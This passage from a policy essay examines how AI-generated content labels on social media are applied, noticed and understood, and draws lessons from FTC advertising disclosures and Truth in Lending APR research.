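| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The two tests aren't directly comparable. Indicator used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, while Rijsbosch and colleagues tried ten tools, with no more than two files from each. The results depend heavily on whether a platform can detect the kind of marking a tool adds. In March, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to the IPTC, the news-industry body whose metadata standard Meta had used. By September, TikTok labelled the one Meta image in the test. Instagram's improvement is probably too large to be explained by the choice of files, but its exact size means little.

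Labelling in samples of real posts has also improved, though less clearly. The non-profit AI Forensics searched TikTok and Instagram for hashtags such as "#health" and "#trump" in June 2025. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58 per cent of the AI content on TikTok had no label or other disclosure in one round of the search, and 41 per cent in another. On Instagram, 3 of 13 AI posts had a label. Only 17 per cent of videos that mixed AI and ordinary footage had a label, compared with 53 per cent of those made entirely with AI.

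In this first study, creators had added all but one of the TikTok labels. *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a larger study two months later, followed 354 TikTok accounts that post almost only AI-generated videos. It found that 55 per cent of the posts had no label or disclosure, and that TikTok itself had labelled only 1.38 per cent. Of the creators, 10 per cent labelled consistently and 30 per cent never did.

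By the summer of 2026, platforms were adding more labels themselves. But the EU's rules had barely begun to apply when Rijsbosch and colleagues collected the posts they studied, so their results are best read as a baseline for judging the AI Act.

### What creators lose by disclosing

Creators with nothing to hide may still avoid a label if it would shrink their audience. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer; Carney, Riveros and Tully) that found engagement can fall when content carries an AI label. Advertising disclosures seem to have had the same effect in Germany. Mitchell told the Rotman School of Management that engagement fell there, and suggested that people respond less to a post once they know it is an advertisement.

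Other evidence suggests that the loss is small or doesn't exist. Neither of the TikTok studies by Stanusch and colleagues found a meaningful link between a label and a video's reach. Tubefilter (2026), a trade publication, cites 2025 research in which labels did not significantly change how users engaged with posts. For advertising, MediaCat's *Study* reports that Instagram posts tagged "#ad" attracted more likes and comments on average than commercial posts without such a tag. It also mentions a meta-analysis which found that disclosing sponsorship had no significant direct effect on marketing outcomes.

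The Instagram comparison is weak evidence, partly because a trade body for influencer marketing helped to produce it. Brands that insist on disclosure may also hire more popular influencers, which would make the tag look helpful even if it put some viewers off. The same problem affects any simple comparison of labelled and unlabelled AI videos. The average loss is probably modest and may vary a good deal with the type of content.

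A modest loss is enough to discourage disclosure when the chance of a penalty is close to zero. The decision also depends on the loss creators expect, which may be larger than the real one. Stanusch and colleagues noticed that some TikTok accounts removed the AI hashtags from their videos for a day and then restored them. The researchers took this as a sign that creators worry a label will reduce their reach.

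For someone who posts a deepfake in order to deceive people, the cost of disclosing is the whole value of the deception.

### How far the comparison with lenders holds

A lender has a licence, an address and customers who hold copies of their contracts. An inspector can open a file and see at once whether it states the APR. A borrower who discovers an omission knows whom to complain about.

A person who posts a deceptive video may be anonymous or live abroad, and under the AI Act a private individual has no duty to label it. Several accounts that Stanusch and colleagues were following changed their names, or disappeared and started again elsewhere with similar videos. Even established influencers can be hard for authorities to trace. ICPEN reports that in the European check, 78 per cent of influencers were engaged in commercial activity but only 36 per cent had registered as traders.

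Proof is an even greater obstacle. A loan contract without an APR is itself evidence of a violation, but with an unlabelled video, someone must first show that AI made it. The trained coders in the 2026 audit disagreed on one post in six, and an enforcement agency would need stronger proof than a coder's judgement before it imposed a fine. As AI-generated video becomes more realistic, that proof will become harder to get from the picture alone.

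The companies that make AI tools and run platforms are much more like banks. There are relatively few large ones, regulators know where to find them, and anyone can test them by uploading a file of known origin. The communications scholar Claire Wardle told Indicator that researchers and regulators should carry out such audits regularly and not assume that a system works because a company has launched it. Truth in Lending gives some reason to expect regular audits to help, since biased borrowers paid no significant penalty at the lenders that were regularly inspected.

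A bank knows the interest rate on its own loans, but a platform often doesn't know how a video was made. If the file has no readable mark, the platform has to guess from the content and may label genuine footage as AI-generated. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the share of labelled videos rose sharply among those uploaded from July onwards. Because the system can make mistakes, YouTube lets creators remove the labels it adds, though not labels based on more reliable signals. Dishonest creators can use this option to remove correct labels.

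## Whether people notice it

Even if a label stays on a video, it doesn't inform people who scroll past without seeing it. Viewers depend on the label most when they can't tell from the content itself that it is AI-generated. In a pretest for *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement*, a 2026 experiment with young TikTok users, only 17.3 per cent of viewers identified a realistic synthetic clip of a reporter as AI-generated.

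Noticing a label means paying it some attention, whether or not one understands it. Researchers can't observe attention directly, so they use substitutes. Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long. In a recall test, people say afterwards whether they remember a notice and what it said. In a recognition test, researchers check whether people realised what the notice was meant to convey, for example that an article was an advertisement. *Invisible transparency* combined these methods in an experiment with 120 people on the notices that Facebook attaches to political advertisements. It measured whether people looked at the notice, recalled it and could name the sponsor.

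Each method of measuring whether people notice a label has a weakness. Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, reviewed 23 studies and warn that looking at something doesn't show that a person understood, trusted or remembered it. Recall tests miss people who saw the label and forgot it. Testing whether people recognise the content for what it is comes closest to what a regulator wants, but it mixes noticing with understanding. Viewers may also recognise an advertisement from its sales talk without the label, so a good experiment includes a group that sees no label.

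### What "clear and conspicuous" means

The FTC took decades to spell out how noticeable a disclosure must be. It issued its endorsement guides in 1980 and extended them to bloggers in 2009, but it added a strict definition of "clear and conspicuous" only in 2023, as Kelley Drye's *New Endorsement Guides Include Big Changes, But Few Surprises* points out.

The FTC's guidance on online advertising, known as the Dot Com Disclosures and revised in 2013, advised advertisers to put a notice as close as possible to the claim it qualifies. A 2015 policy statement dealt with native advertising, which resembles the articles, search results or posts around it. Under that policy, Loeb & Loeb (2018) explain, an advertisement is deceptive if it "materially misleads consumers" about its commercial nature. JD Supra's *The FTC and Deceptive Advertising* notes that it is enough to imply that promotional content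 is independent or impartial. An advertisement can therefore be deceptive without stating anything false, and the notice has to correct the impression its layout creates.

Under the FTC's 2023 definition, a written notice should stand out through its size, contrast, position and time on screen. A spoken notice should be loud and slow enough for ordinary people to follow. The wording must be easy to understand. A visual endorsement needs a visual notice, a spoken endorsement needs a spoken one, and an endorsement that uses both needs both. The FTC sets no measurements, whereas China's standard for AI labels specifies the height of the lettering.

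According to Davis+Gilbert's *FTC Updates Endorsement Guides for Modern Marketing and Advertising* (2023), a notice on an image-based platform is not conspicuous enough if it appears only above the photo, at the end of a long caption, or in small type that blends into the background. A notice in the corner of a video may also be too easy to miss.

Online notices must be unavoidable, which is a stricter requirement than those on size and contrast, which are matters of degree. Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Finalizes Changes to Endorsement Guides* shows that this requirement applies in addition to the others, so a notice in large red type would still fail if readers had to click a "more" link to see it. The FTC took the "more" example from its own case against the company Teami.

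The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, argued that unavoidable disclosures were unlikely to benefit consumers, and the Association of National Advertisers wanted more flexibility. The FTC replied in its Federal Register notice that online disclosures must be unavoidable to be effective. If an advertisement targets older people, the FTC will judge the disclosure from the point of view of older people, including those with poor sight or hearing. An advertisement aimed at people who don't understand English can't carry its disclosure in English.

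An unavoidable notice is certain to be on the screen, but people can still fail to look at it.

### Better notices that many people still miss

Publishers usually put the notice on a native advertisement at the top of the page. In two experiments, reported in *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) found that more readers recognised the content as advertising when the notice was in the middle or at the bottom. Notices with the word "advertising" or "sponsored" also increased recognition. Eye tracking helped explain the effect of position, as readers paid more attention to the lower notices. People probably start at the headline and read down, so they never look at a line above it. Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* also reports that people were most likely to notice a disclosure in the middle of the page.

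In *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018) measured how much a disclosure's design could help readers recognise advertising. Most of their representative sample of 800 American adults read a 515-word article about smartphones and online banking, which carried a notice that Bank of America had sponsored it. The page looked like one from Vox, the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. Later in the survey, the researchers asked whether the page had contained any advertising and, if so, where. They counted anyone who said the article was or seemed like advertising as having recognised it.

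Only 9 per cent of readers recognised the article as an advertisement. The wording of the notice affected how many did. The figure was 3.4 per cent when the notice read "partner content", 9.8 per cent when it read "sponsored content", and 12.0 per cent when it called the article a paid advertisement from a bank. Design also made a difference, with 5.5 per cent recognising the advertisement when the notice was in small, light grey type and 11.0 per cent when it was in larger type on a red background.

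The red box doubled recognition, but 89 per cent of the readers shown it still did not recognise the advertisement. A regulator would therefore approve the new design if it only had to beat the old one, but not if most readers had to know that they were reading an advertisement. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite several earlier experiments with similarly low recognition, in which fewer than 20 per cent of readers correctly identified sponsored articles.

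The true figure may have been somewhat higher. Participants did another task before answering the questions, so some may have seen the notice and forgotten it. Others may have thought "advertising" meant banner advertisements. But the notice would count as a success only if the test had missed most of the people who recognised the article as advertising.

Publishers also have a reason to prefer a faint notice. On a seven-point scale, readers who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on average, compared with 4.46 among those who did not. Some of that gap may be because the readers who recognised it tended to be younger and better educated.

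The FTC's staff published a smaller test in December 2017. According to MediaPost's *FTC*, 24 people saw search results and native advertisements roughly as they originally appeared, and 24 others saw versions with more prominent notices. Covington & Burling's *FTC Studies Effectiveness of Disclosures in Contexts of Search Engines* (2018) lists the sites, which included Google, Bing, Yahoo and *Time*. The test used both desktop and phone pages. To make the notices more prominent, the staff moved them above or to the left of the advertisement, darkened the text, added borders or coloured backgrounds, and replaced words such as "Sponsored" with "Ad".

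DWT's *FTC Issues Staff Report on Consumer Recognition of Paid Advertising* (2018) reports that these changes together raised recognition by 21 percentage points, but that a substantial portion of participants still failed to recognise advertisements. Covington & Burling add that the researchers judged for themselves whether each participant had recognised an advertisement, and did not test the significance of any single change. The study is therefore much stronger evidence for a general overhaul of weak notices than for any particular border or colour.

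The study also found that participants spent 21 per cent less time looking at the advertisements with improved notices, so a label can work better while the content gets less attention. Some participants believed that every search result promoting a business was a paid advertisement. They would score perfectly on a test that contained only advertisements, so a useful test of AI labels has to include ordinary content and count how often people mistake it for AI-generated content.

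Britain's Advertising Standards Authority ran a test that was much closer to social media and included ordinary content. For its *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2025), 1,900 people aged 13 to 64 marked each post in a simulated feed as definitely, maybe or not an advertisement. They chose "definitely" about 74 per cent of the time for brands' own advertisements but only 54 per cent of the time for influencers'. They also mistook many ordinary posts for advertisements. The influencer figure is far above Amazeen and Wojdynski's 9 per cent partly because the participants knew they were looking for advertisements, so people scrolling for fun would probably do worse.

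Each participant saw influencer posts with different labels or none, so the researchers could compare labels on the same post. "AD", "#ad", "Paid Partnership" and TikTok's "Commission Paid" did best, while "#gifted" and "#thanks" often did no better than no label. Participants wanted the label inside the picture or at the start of the caption, and 79 per cent thought influencers should put it up front, with no extra click. People look first at the picture in a feed but skip the space above the headline on a news page, which would explain the apparent conflict between this preference and Wojdynski and Evans's finding about the top of the page.

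### Where AI labels appear on the screen

Many AI labels would fail the standard in the FTC's endorsement guides, which don't cover such labels but offer a useful way to judge them. Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in a post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. In the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026, only 60 per cent of Instagram's labels and 82 per cent of YouTube's were directly visible, compared with all of those on TikTok and X.

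Hidden labels also distort comparisons between platforms. Instagram had labelled 34 per cent of the posts in that collection and TikTok 21 per cent. But if only 60 per cent of Instagram's labels are visible, someone scrolling sees a label on about 20 per cent of its posts (0.34 × 0.6 = 0.204), almost the same as on TikTok.

Of 141 posts that the researchers classed as AI-generated or 3D-rendered, 31 carried a visible mark inside the picture, such as a watermark or overlaid text. In 14 of those 31, the only mark was a small Gemini sign in the bottom right corner, which a viewer who doesn't know Google's logo wouldn't understand.

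The European code of practice avoids the worst of this by putting the label on the content, but it suggests the top right corner, where people may overlook it. The FTC warns that people may miss a notice in the corner of a video, and in the 2017 study its staff moved notices out of the top right corner because they expected people to overlook them there. The comparison is inexact because those notices were beside advertisements on a web page, not on top of a picture. A platform could settle the question with a small eye-tracking study that tests the label in several positions.

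People do look at AI labels when there is little else to see. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces for a few seconds each. Some faces had no label, and others were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", sometimes falsely. Labelled faces produced a stronger early electrical response in the brain, of a kind that researchers associate with detecting something unexpected. Participants' eyes also stopped more often on labelled faces, but more briefly each time. Total viewing time did not increase, so the label redistributed attention without adding to it.

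A label is easier to notice when people see a single face in a laboratory than on Instagram, where it competes with captions, buttons, movement and the next post. *Blending in or standing out?* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 152 people viewed mock Instagram feeds. They looked at sponsored posts less often and for less time than at ordinary ones. They may have noticed the signs of advertising and moved on, which a label ought to allow, but moving on also left them less time to read the label. People may look longer at a startling AI-generated post, but they may spend the extra time on the picture rather than the label.

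### Text and icons on a video advertisement

MediaScience, an advertising research company, tested four formats of AI label in 2026. According to Marketing Dive, 900 Americans took part. Some saw an AI-generated video advertisement without a label, and the others saw it with an icon throughout, text throughout, text in the first three seconds, or text in seconds four to six. The researchers measured how many people knew that AI had generated the advertisement.

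Even without a label, 36 per cent knew. The label's job was to inform the other 64 per cent, so a fair measure of its success is

share newly informed = (awareness with label − awareness without) ÷ (100% − awareness without)

For text throughout, this gives (49 − 36) ÷ 64, or about 20 per cent.

| Label | Viewers who knew the ad was AI-generated | Gain over no label | Share newly informed |
|---|---|---|---|
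| None | 36% | – | – |
| Icon throughout | 38% | 2 points | 3% |
| Text in seconds 4–6 | 40% | 4 points | 6% |
| Text in first 3 seconds | 46% | 10 points | 16% |
| Text throughout | 49% | 13 points | 20% |

The best label therefore left about four in five of the viewers who needed it uninformed. TV Tech, a trade magazine, reports the same result as a 36 per cent increase in awareness, which is correct relative to the starting level but sounds more impressive than a rise of 13 percentage points.

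If the five groups were equal in size, each had 180 people, and a gap of less than about 10 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. Text shown throughout clearly did better than both the icon and no label, and early text probably worked too. The figures can't establish that early text works better than later text, or that the icon had any effect.

MediaScience ran the study with the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research centre at Adelaide University, and with MediaPet, an AI video platform that MediaScience developed. The study's main message to advertisers was that labels do no harm. In the groups shown a text label, 69 or 70 per cent of people liked the advertisement, compared with 63 per cent without a label and 56 per cent with the icon. Without a label, 51 per cent had a positive attitude to the brand, compared with 44 per cent with the icon. TV Tech reports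 that none of these differences was significant. A company that sells AI video has an interest in this conclusion, and a label that most people miss is unlikely to do much damage. Such a company has less to gain from showing that one format informs people better than another, so that part of the study deserves more trust.

People also liked the icon best, with 42 per cent preferring it, although it did the least to inform them. Legislators who consult the public about label design could therefore easily adopt the least effective option. MediaScience's chief executive, Duane Varan, thinks that educating people about the icon would probably help but that text is necessary at first. Viewers may have seen the icon without knowing what it meant, and a test of awareness can't distinguish that from not seeing it.

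This matters in Europe, where deployers can meet the code's design rules with an icon that contains only the letters "AI". That icon may work better than MediaScience's, and the European Commission found its own designs highly noticeable. But people judging a label look for it, unlike people watching an advertisement. A free icon that adds a word to the letters is the safer choice.

Timing is less of a problem, because the Chinese and European rules both put the label at the start of a video, much like the three-second text that raised awareness by 10 points. But neither requires the continuous text that worked best, so a viewer who looks up five seconds into a clip may not see a label.

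### What repetition does to a label

Most of these experiments measured how people responded to a few labels over a short time, but social media users will see the same label thousands of times. People respond less to something they encounter repeatedly without consequence, an effect called habituation.

People can get used to a warning quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. Warnings whose appearance varied held attention better.

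Security warnings interrupt people who are trying to do something else, which gives them a reason to click the warnings away. AI labels don't interrupt, so viewers may resent them less, but they can also ignore them without effort. The experiment with TikTok users suggests that much of the attention AI labels now receive comes from novelty. Labels made people more willing to keep watching, which the researchers attribute to curiosity about how someone had made the clip. That curiosity will probably fade as AI-generated clips become ordinary.

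How quickly people stop noticing labels depends partly on how many they see. Someone who scrolls through 200 posts in an evening, a fifth of them labelled, passes 40 labels. If 39 are on cartoon animals and holiday photos with a replaced sky, they learn that labels are not worth reading, and may ignore the fortieth even if it is on a fabricated bombing. This risk is greater under China's broad duty to label than under the EU's narrower duty for deepfakes. But the platforms' own policies in Europe cover more than deepfakes, so European users may get used to labels about as quickly.

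A uniform icon is easier to learn, which is the main argument for a common European design, but people also most readily stop noticing a mark that always looks the same. Designers could keep the wording constant and vary the colour, position or movement, though each variation makes the mark harder to recognise.

Habituation is also the best argument for hiding labels in descriptions. If a platform moves the label on a retouched landscape out of sight, people may pay more attention to the one on a fake news clip. The FTC insists on unavoidable notices without accounting for this benefit, because it considers each advertisement separately. The argument holds only if platforms hide the labels on harmless content and leave those on deceptive content in plain view.

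## What Truth in Lending taught borrowers and what it did not

People who notice a disclosure can still fail to understand it. The Truth in Lending Act has an unusually long record of evidence on this. Researchers began surveying borrowers in 1969, the year the act took effect, and regulators later tested the disclosure forms.

### Rates that borrowers could not compare

Senator Douglas wanted to remove what he called the "disguises and camouflage" around the price of credit, as Fleming recounts. Lenders already quoted prices before the Act, and many state laws required them to, but each kind of lender had its own way of calculating them, as the economist Durkin (2008) explains in *Should Consumer Disclosures Be Updated?* Shops and car dealers often used an "add-on" rate, charging a percentage of the original loan for each year and adding the charge to the debt. Banks often used a "discount"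 rate and subtracted the charge from the loan at the start, as the Morris Plan banks had done. Credit unions and finance companies commonly quoted a monthly rate on whatever the borrower still owed.

A borrower who takes out a one-year loan of $1,000 at 10 per cent add-on interest owes $1,100, including a $100 charge, and pays it in 12 instalments of $91.67. Because the debt shrinks over the year, the average balance is only about $556, and the $100 charge is about 18 per cent of that.

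The APR makes this calculation exact. It is 12 times the monthly rate *r* that solves

1,000 = 91.67/(1 + *r*) + 91.67/(1 + *r*)² + … + 91.67/(1 + *r*)¹²

Each term on the right is one payment, scaled down because the borrower makes it later. No simple formula gives *r*, so a computer tries different values until the two sides match, at about 1.498 per cent. This gives an APR of 17.97 per cent. In the first month the borrower pays $14.98 in interest on the full $1,000, and the rest of the instalment reduces the debt to about $923. By the last month the debt is about $90 and the interest is $1.35. The 12 monthly interest charges add up to $100.

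A borrower who wanted $1,000 for a year might have received these three invented quotes:

| Quoted rate | Monthly payment | Finance charge | APR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent add-on | $91.67 | $100.00 | 18.0% |
| 10 per cent discount | $92.59 | $111.11 | 19.9% |
| 1.25 per cent a month on the unpaid balance | $90.26 | $83.10 | 15.0% |

The last offer is the cheapest, but a careful borrower who multiplied its monthly rate of 1.25 per cent by 12 would have got 15 per cent and concluded that it was the most expensive. Once every lender has to state the APR, the borrower can rank all three offers at a glance.

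Comparing finance charges would have ranked these offers just as well, because the loan amount and period are the same, but it fails when they differ. Durkin imagines a lender who charges $22.22 on a two-month loan of $222.22, and $222.22 on a 22-month loan of $2,222.22. Both charges are a tenth of the loan, but the APR is 79.15 per cent on the first and 10.14 per cent on the second.

Add-on rates had defenders, because customers could use them to work out payments in their heads. On a $3,000 car loan at 5 per cent for three years, the charge is $450 and the monthly payment a little under $100. Hardly anyone can work out a payment from an APR. Congress still chose the APR, which was reasonable for a law meant to help people shop around, since a borrower can pick the lower of two APRs without knowing how either was calculated.

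### How many borrowers knew the rate

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, originally wrote the Act's detailed rules. The Federal Reserve Board's *Annual Report to Congress on Truth in Lending for the Year 1978* (1979) gives the results of 2,563 interviews from the summer of 1977, which show that awareness of the APR had risen since 1970. Among people with recent closed-end credit, meaning a fixed sum repaid on a schedule, it rose from 38.3 to 54.5 per cent. It rose from 55.5 to 64.7 per cent for store accounts with revolving credit, and from 63.4 to 71.3 per cent for bank credit cards.

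The largest known rise in awareness came around the time the Act took effect. Durkin's *Consumers and Credit Disclosures* reports that 27 per cent of credit card holders were aware of their rate before the Act, compared with 63 per cent 15 months after it took effect. By 2000 the figure was 85 or 91 per cent, depending on how awareness is defined.

These surveys used a lenient test. Interviewers couldn't see people's contracts, so the researchers counted borrowers as aware of their rate if they named one within a plausible range for the market at the time. If that range had been 9 to 15 per cent, a borrower paying 15 who said 9 would have counted as aware.

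Card holders also had an easier question to answer, because department stores in nearly every state charged 18 per cent on revolving credit in 1971. Mandell's *Consumer Knowledge and Understanding of Consumer Credit* reports a telephone survey of 1,229 families from that year. Of the families with both a bank card and a store card, 52 per cent correctly gave the store rate, compared with 18 per cent of those with neither. When asked about car loans, which had no standard rate, 36 per cent of all the families had no idea of the rate, and another 12 per cent gave an implausible 6 per cent or less.

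In a separate study, Mandell set borrowers a harder test, asking them to estimate the rate on their own car loans. Accuracy rose from about 45 per cent before the Act to 53 per cent after it, an effect Mandell called "almost negligible". The article doesn't define accuracy, which could mean the share of borrowers who were right or how close their estimates came. Mandell suspected that most people didn't understand interest rates well enough to want to remember the one a lender disclosed.

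The two sets of results are compatible, since many people apparently learned roughly what credit costs but far fewer learned what their own loan cost. The Act probably caused much of the jump in card holders' awareness between 1969 and 1970, because education and habits rarely change that much in 15 months. The slower rise over the next three decades is harder to explain. Durkin points out that better schooling, wider use of credit and more effective advertising could all have contributed.

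Borrowers learned to look for the rate. In the 1977 survey, more than 75 per cent of people named it as an important credit term, many more than named the size of the payments, which lenders and researchers had traditionally thought mattered most. But almost three-quarters agreed that Truth in Lending statements were complicated, and nearly two-thirds thought people didn't read them carefully.

The forms had also grown. Douglas's original 1960 bill ran to three and a half pages of large type and required only two figures, the finance charge and a simple annual rate. By 2007, Durkin listed 20 required disclosures for an ordinary closed-end loan, some of them redundant. For example, a lender had to state the total of payments, although a borrower could multiply the monthly payment by the number of months.

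### The FTC's experiment with mortgage forms

In 2005 the FTC tested whether people could use the mortgage forms then in use, and whether a better form would help. *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, by Lacko and Pappalardo, reports the results for 819 recent mortgage borrowers in 12 places across the United States. About half had used a subprime lender, which specialises in borrowers with weaker credit records.

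Each participant received the paperwork for two hypothetical loans and answered questions about them. Half saw the forms then in use, the Truth in Lending statement and a separate estimate of closing costs. The other half saw a prototype designed by FTC staff. Some participants had simple loans and others had complex ones, with features such as a balloon payment (a large sum due at the end) and a penalty for repaying early. Participants could keep looking at the forms while they answered, as Lacko and Pappalardo (2008) explain in *Improving Mortgage Disclosures*, a presentation of the study, so poor memory can't explain wrong answers.

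People with the prototype answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 61 per cent for people with the current forms. The gain was larger for complex loans (from 56 to 78 per cent) than for simple ones (from 66 to 82 per cent). The share of people who got at least 70 per cent of the questions right rose from 29 to 80 per cent.

| What participants had to identify | Wrong with current forms | Wrong with prototype |
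|---|---|---|
| The APR | 20% | 5% |
| The loan amount | 51% | 13% |
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Which of two loans was cheaper | 37% | 24% |
| That the loan included optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| That refinancing within two years would bring a penalty | 68% | 44% |
| The balloon payment | 30% | 30% |
| Why the APR and the interest rate can differ | 79% | 59% |

With the prototype, 95 per cent of people could find the APR, but only 41 per cent could say why it might differ from the interest rate. (The APR includes some fees as well as interest.) The APR exists to help people choose the cheaper loan, but about a quarter of the prototype group couldn't tell which loan was cheaper. Some of those who chose correctly may have guessed, since there were only two loans.

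The prototype's designers set aside earlier forms and asked what a borrower needs to know. They drew on a financial analysis of mortgages, the FTC's cases against deceptive lenders, and 36 interviews with recent borrowers in Maryland. They summarised the key costs on the first of the prototype's three pages and left out information that was confusing or less important. The interviews showed that some official terms misled people. Many borrowers took the "amount financed" to be the size of their loan, when it was the loan minus certain charges paid in advance. Many also thought a "discount fee" was a discount they had received, when it was a fee they had paid.

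The 19-point gain has more than one cause. The law didn't require the current forms to state total up-front charges, so the prototype succeeded on that item largely by adding the figure. The tested version of the current forms did state the loan amount, but half the participants still got it wrong, probably because the "amount financed" stood nearby and looked like the answer. The prototype helped there by removing the misleading figure.

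The test may also overstate how well both designs work. Real borrowers often rely on a loan officer to explain the papers, and the loan officer may not be neutral. The FTC's staff tested their own form against the current forms, which they wanted to replace, and covered only fixed-rate loans. But the current forms had an advantage too, because the tested version contained more information than the law required.

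People with good credit also struggled with the current forms. Customers of prime lenders answered 62.0 per cent of the questions correctly, and customers of subprime lenders 59.6 per cent. On complex loans, the prototype improved the two groups' scores by 21.6 and 22.4 points. But better comprehension may not improve everyone's choices equally. *The Distributional Costs of Effective Consumer Regulation*, by Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler, used experiments with about 3,500 participants to study how disclosure formats affected choices among credit card gift cards. They conclude on the Oxford Law Blogs that even a disclosure that works can affect people with different incomes unevenly.

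### Testing the credit card table

Since 1988, American law has required credit card offers to summarise their main terms in a table, known as the Schumer box after the member of Congress who proposed it. When the Federal Reserve revised its card rules, it hired a research company, Macro International, to test several designs. *Design and Testing of Effective Truth in Lending Disclosures* (2008) describes a test with 1,022 card holders, recruited in shopping centres in seven cities. Each person looked at one of eight versions of the table and one of 12 monthly statements, then answered questions about them.

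When the table gave the fee for exceeding the credit limit on the front of the page, 68.7 per cent of people could identify it, compared with 40.6 per cent when it was on the back. Finer changes to the table had much less effect. When it listed the APRs for different transactions in separate rows, 70.2 per cent could identify one of them, compared with 65.6 per cent when it did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

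Grouping a statement's transactions by type, with all the fees together, raised the share of people who could count their fees from 28.1 to 53.6 per cent, but made it harder to match each fee to its transaction. A designer therefore has to decide which question the reader most needs to answer.

The clearest failure involved a second kind of APR, which included certain fees as well as interest. Some consumer groups considered it the best measure of what credit really cost. Suppose someone withdraws $300 with a credit card that charges 24 per cent a year and a $9 fee. In the first month the interest is $6 and the total charge is $15, or 5 per cent of the balance, so the fee-inclusive APR is 60 per cent. The next month there is no new fee, so the figure falls to 24 per cent.

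Few participants understood the fee-inclusive APR. Only 6.8 per cent knew that it would return to the ordinary rate if they made no further withdrawals, while 39.3 per cent expected it to stay the same. It also made the ordinary rate harder to identify. On statements without the fee-inclusive APR, 66.6 per cent of people could identify their ordinary rate on cash withdrawals, compared with 53.4 per cent on statements that included it. Hogarth and Merry report that the Federal Reserve dropped the requirement to show it and had card companies show the ordinary APR and the amount of the fees separately.

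Interviews revealed problems with terms that experts had thought were plain. Some people took "default rate", the higher rate a card company charged after a missed payment, to mean the normal rate, like a default setting on a computer. The Federal Reserve replaced it with "penalty APR". It also changed "grace period" to "how to avoid paying interest on purchases", which is longer but tells people what the information is for.

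Explanations can fail too. Macro International's interviewers asked people three questions about how banks divide a payment between balances with different interest rates, then gave them a written explanation and asked again. The share who answered all three correctly rose only from 17.7 to 22.9 per cent. About a fifth of those who had been right the first time made at least one mistake after reading the explanation.

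### Card disclosures on phones

Sovern, a law professor, points out that in 2007 the Federal Reserve decided an electronic disclosure was clear enough if it would be clear on a typical home computer monitor. The Fed reasoned that lenders can't control what device a customer uses. In *Not-So-Smartphone Disclosures* (2023), Sovern and Heydari tested how people coped with card disclosures on smaller screens by surveying 659 people, about half on computers and half on phones. They reused many of the questions from the 2008 study.

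An early draft reported that people understood the disclosures less well on phones. The researchers later found that the difference came largely from iPhone users, who failed to give the right answer nearly half the time. Samsung users did about as well as people at computers. *Samsungs, iPhones and Not-So-Smartphone Disclosures*, Sovern's account of the revision, concludes that small screens can't explain the result. The cause remains unknown, but people choose their own phones, so Samsung owners may differ from iPhone owners in ways that help them understand disclosures.

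The larger problem was that people did poorly on every device. On average, they failed to give the correct answer more than a third of the time. Sovern and Heydari note in their *American Banker* op-ed that more than half the participants would have failed at a pass mark of 65 per cent, and that only seven got everything right.

People were also 36 per cent more likely to answer correctly about penalty fees, such as those for late payment, than about penalty interest rates and other fees. American law limits the size of penalty fees but not the other charges, so borrowers had the weakest understanding of the charges for which it was their only protection.

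### What an AI label can borrow from the APR

Like Truth in Lending, AI labelling laws could require a single standard term. Borrowers learned to look for the rate partly because every lender had to state it the same way, and awareness among card holders kept rising for three decades. AI labels are much newer, so people's poor understanding of them may not last. But "amount financed" was also a standard term, and standardizing it spread the same misunderstanding to borrowers everywhere. A regulator should find out what people take a term to mean before requiring it.

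Researchers could test AI labels the way the FTC and Federal Reserve studies tested lending disclosures. They could show people a labelled picture and ask questions with right answers, for example whether any part of it came from a camera, or whether the label tells them if the event really happened. A comparison group would see no label or a different one. Lacko and Pappalardo argue that officials should not require a new mortgage disclosure until such a test shows that it works better than the old one. The same rule would be easy to follow for AI labels, since a label is a few words long and a platform can change it far more easily than banks can replace their paperwork.

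A harder lesson to apply is to redesign the disclosure around what people need to know. Someone who sees a video of a politician taking a bribe mainly wants to know whether it happened. A "Made with AI" label doesn't settle that, because AI may have produced the whole scene or only cleaned up the sound. A lender can redesign a form around the borrower's questions because it knows the answers, but a platform often doesn't know whether an event took place, so it may not be able to write the most useful label truthfully.

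The APR also lets borrowers rank competing loans, but an AI label cannot give viewers a similar ranking, however it is worded. "Made with AI" provides no scale or basis for comparison, so viewers have to decide for themselves what it implies.

Mortgage borrowers face a similar difficulty when they have only one offer. About half of those in the Federal Reserve's interviews had contacted a single lender or broker, so they had no second APR for comparison. The Federal Reserve tried to help with a graphic comparing a loan's APR with those of similar loans to borrowers with excellent credit. People still struggled to understand it, and tended to judge loans by the monthly payment, the interest rate and the closing costs.

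A regulator's scale for AI content, such as the percentage of an image that a machine produced, would not measure how misleading the content is. Using AI to put a weapon in someone's hand might change 2 per cent of a news photograph and reverse its meaning, while an AI-generated sky could fill half a holiday picture and mislead nobody. The European icons for "generated" and "modified" content have the same limitation, because they indicate roughly how much AI contributed, and a modified picture may be more deceptive than a wholly generated one.

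## What plain wording achieved in investment documents

The FTC's mortgage prototype beat the old forms partly because its designers added some figures and removed others, so that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better wording. The SEC's plain-English rule is a closer test because it changed how companies must write the opening parts of a prospectus but left most disclosure requirements unchanged.

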